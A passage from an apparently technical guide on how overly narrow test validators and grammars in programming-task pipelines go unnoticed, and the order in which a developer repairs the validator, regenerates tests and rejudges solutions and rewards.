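With five examples in its prompt, ChatGPT wrote 21 grammars whose only fault was being too narrow and three whose only fault was being too broad. One in ten of its valid grammars therefore excluded some permitted inputs, and checking the generated tests would not have revealed this. These proportions may not carry over to current pipelines, because the models are old and grammars are not validators, but they are rare direct evidence of how often a model reads a problem statement too strictly. Sung and colleagues also describe failures in which their trained model turned limits written in words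 into the wrong numbers or added constraints that the statement did not contain.

The true number of narrow grammars is probably higher. Sung and colleagues note that grammars that fail the generality test tend to reject most of the sampled inputs, and conclude that a few samples are enough to identify them. But a grammar that excludes only a rare input would usually pass and be counted as general, so it would not appear among those failures. Their sampling tries to include a test with every variable at its minimum, which helps catch faults at the lower limits, but it doesn't do the same for the maximum. A developer can close this gap by running the grammar's parser on hand-written edge inputs, as with a validator.

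### The order of repairs

Once an edge input has exposed a fault, the developer should read the logged rejections before changing the code. A testlib message gives the variable's name, its value and the range it violated, so repeated rejections of one kind are easy to spot. Eolymp shows the first line of the validator's output beside each rejected test for the same purpose. Comparing each distinct message with the problem statement can reveal several faults at once, and the saved inputs will be needed later. If the pipeline kept no log, the developer can rerun the original generator with the old random seeds and save what the validator rejects.

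After changing the validator, the developer runs it on all the saved edge inputs and on invalid inputs just outside the limits. In the constructed task, a repaired validator should accept a total of 200,000 and reject 200,001. The developer should also run it on the existing suite, in case the repair introduced a new restriction.

The developer then generates new tests, starting from the earliest version of the generator, because later versions may have adapted to the faulty validator. The valid inputs from the log can go straight back into the pool. If the pipeline reduces the pool to a smaller suite, it should keep at least one test for each recovered edge case.

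The new inputs need expected outputs, but the reference solution may never have run on such inputs and may have a bug that went unnoticed because the validator rejected them. The developer should therefore check its outputs on small cases with a brute-force program. Verhoeff and colleagues recommend keeping slow, exhaustive solutions in the package partly for this reason.

Last, the developer runs the enlarged suite on the programs that passed the old one. If every old test remains, the developer can skip the programs that failed, because an added test can't make them pass. If the repair also removed invalid tests or corrected old outputs, the failed programs need a new run too. Contest platforms do the same. Codeforces (2024) announced that after Round 950 it would rejudge all accepted solutions on the successful hacks.

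Each program that changes from pass to fail on a confirmed edge input was wrongly rewarded, so the number of such programs measures how much the faulty validator mattered for that task. If the model has already trained on those rewards, correcting the verdicts does not change its weights. The developer can return to a saved version from before the affected tasks or continue training with the repaired suite.
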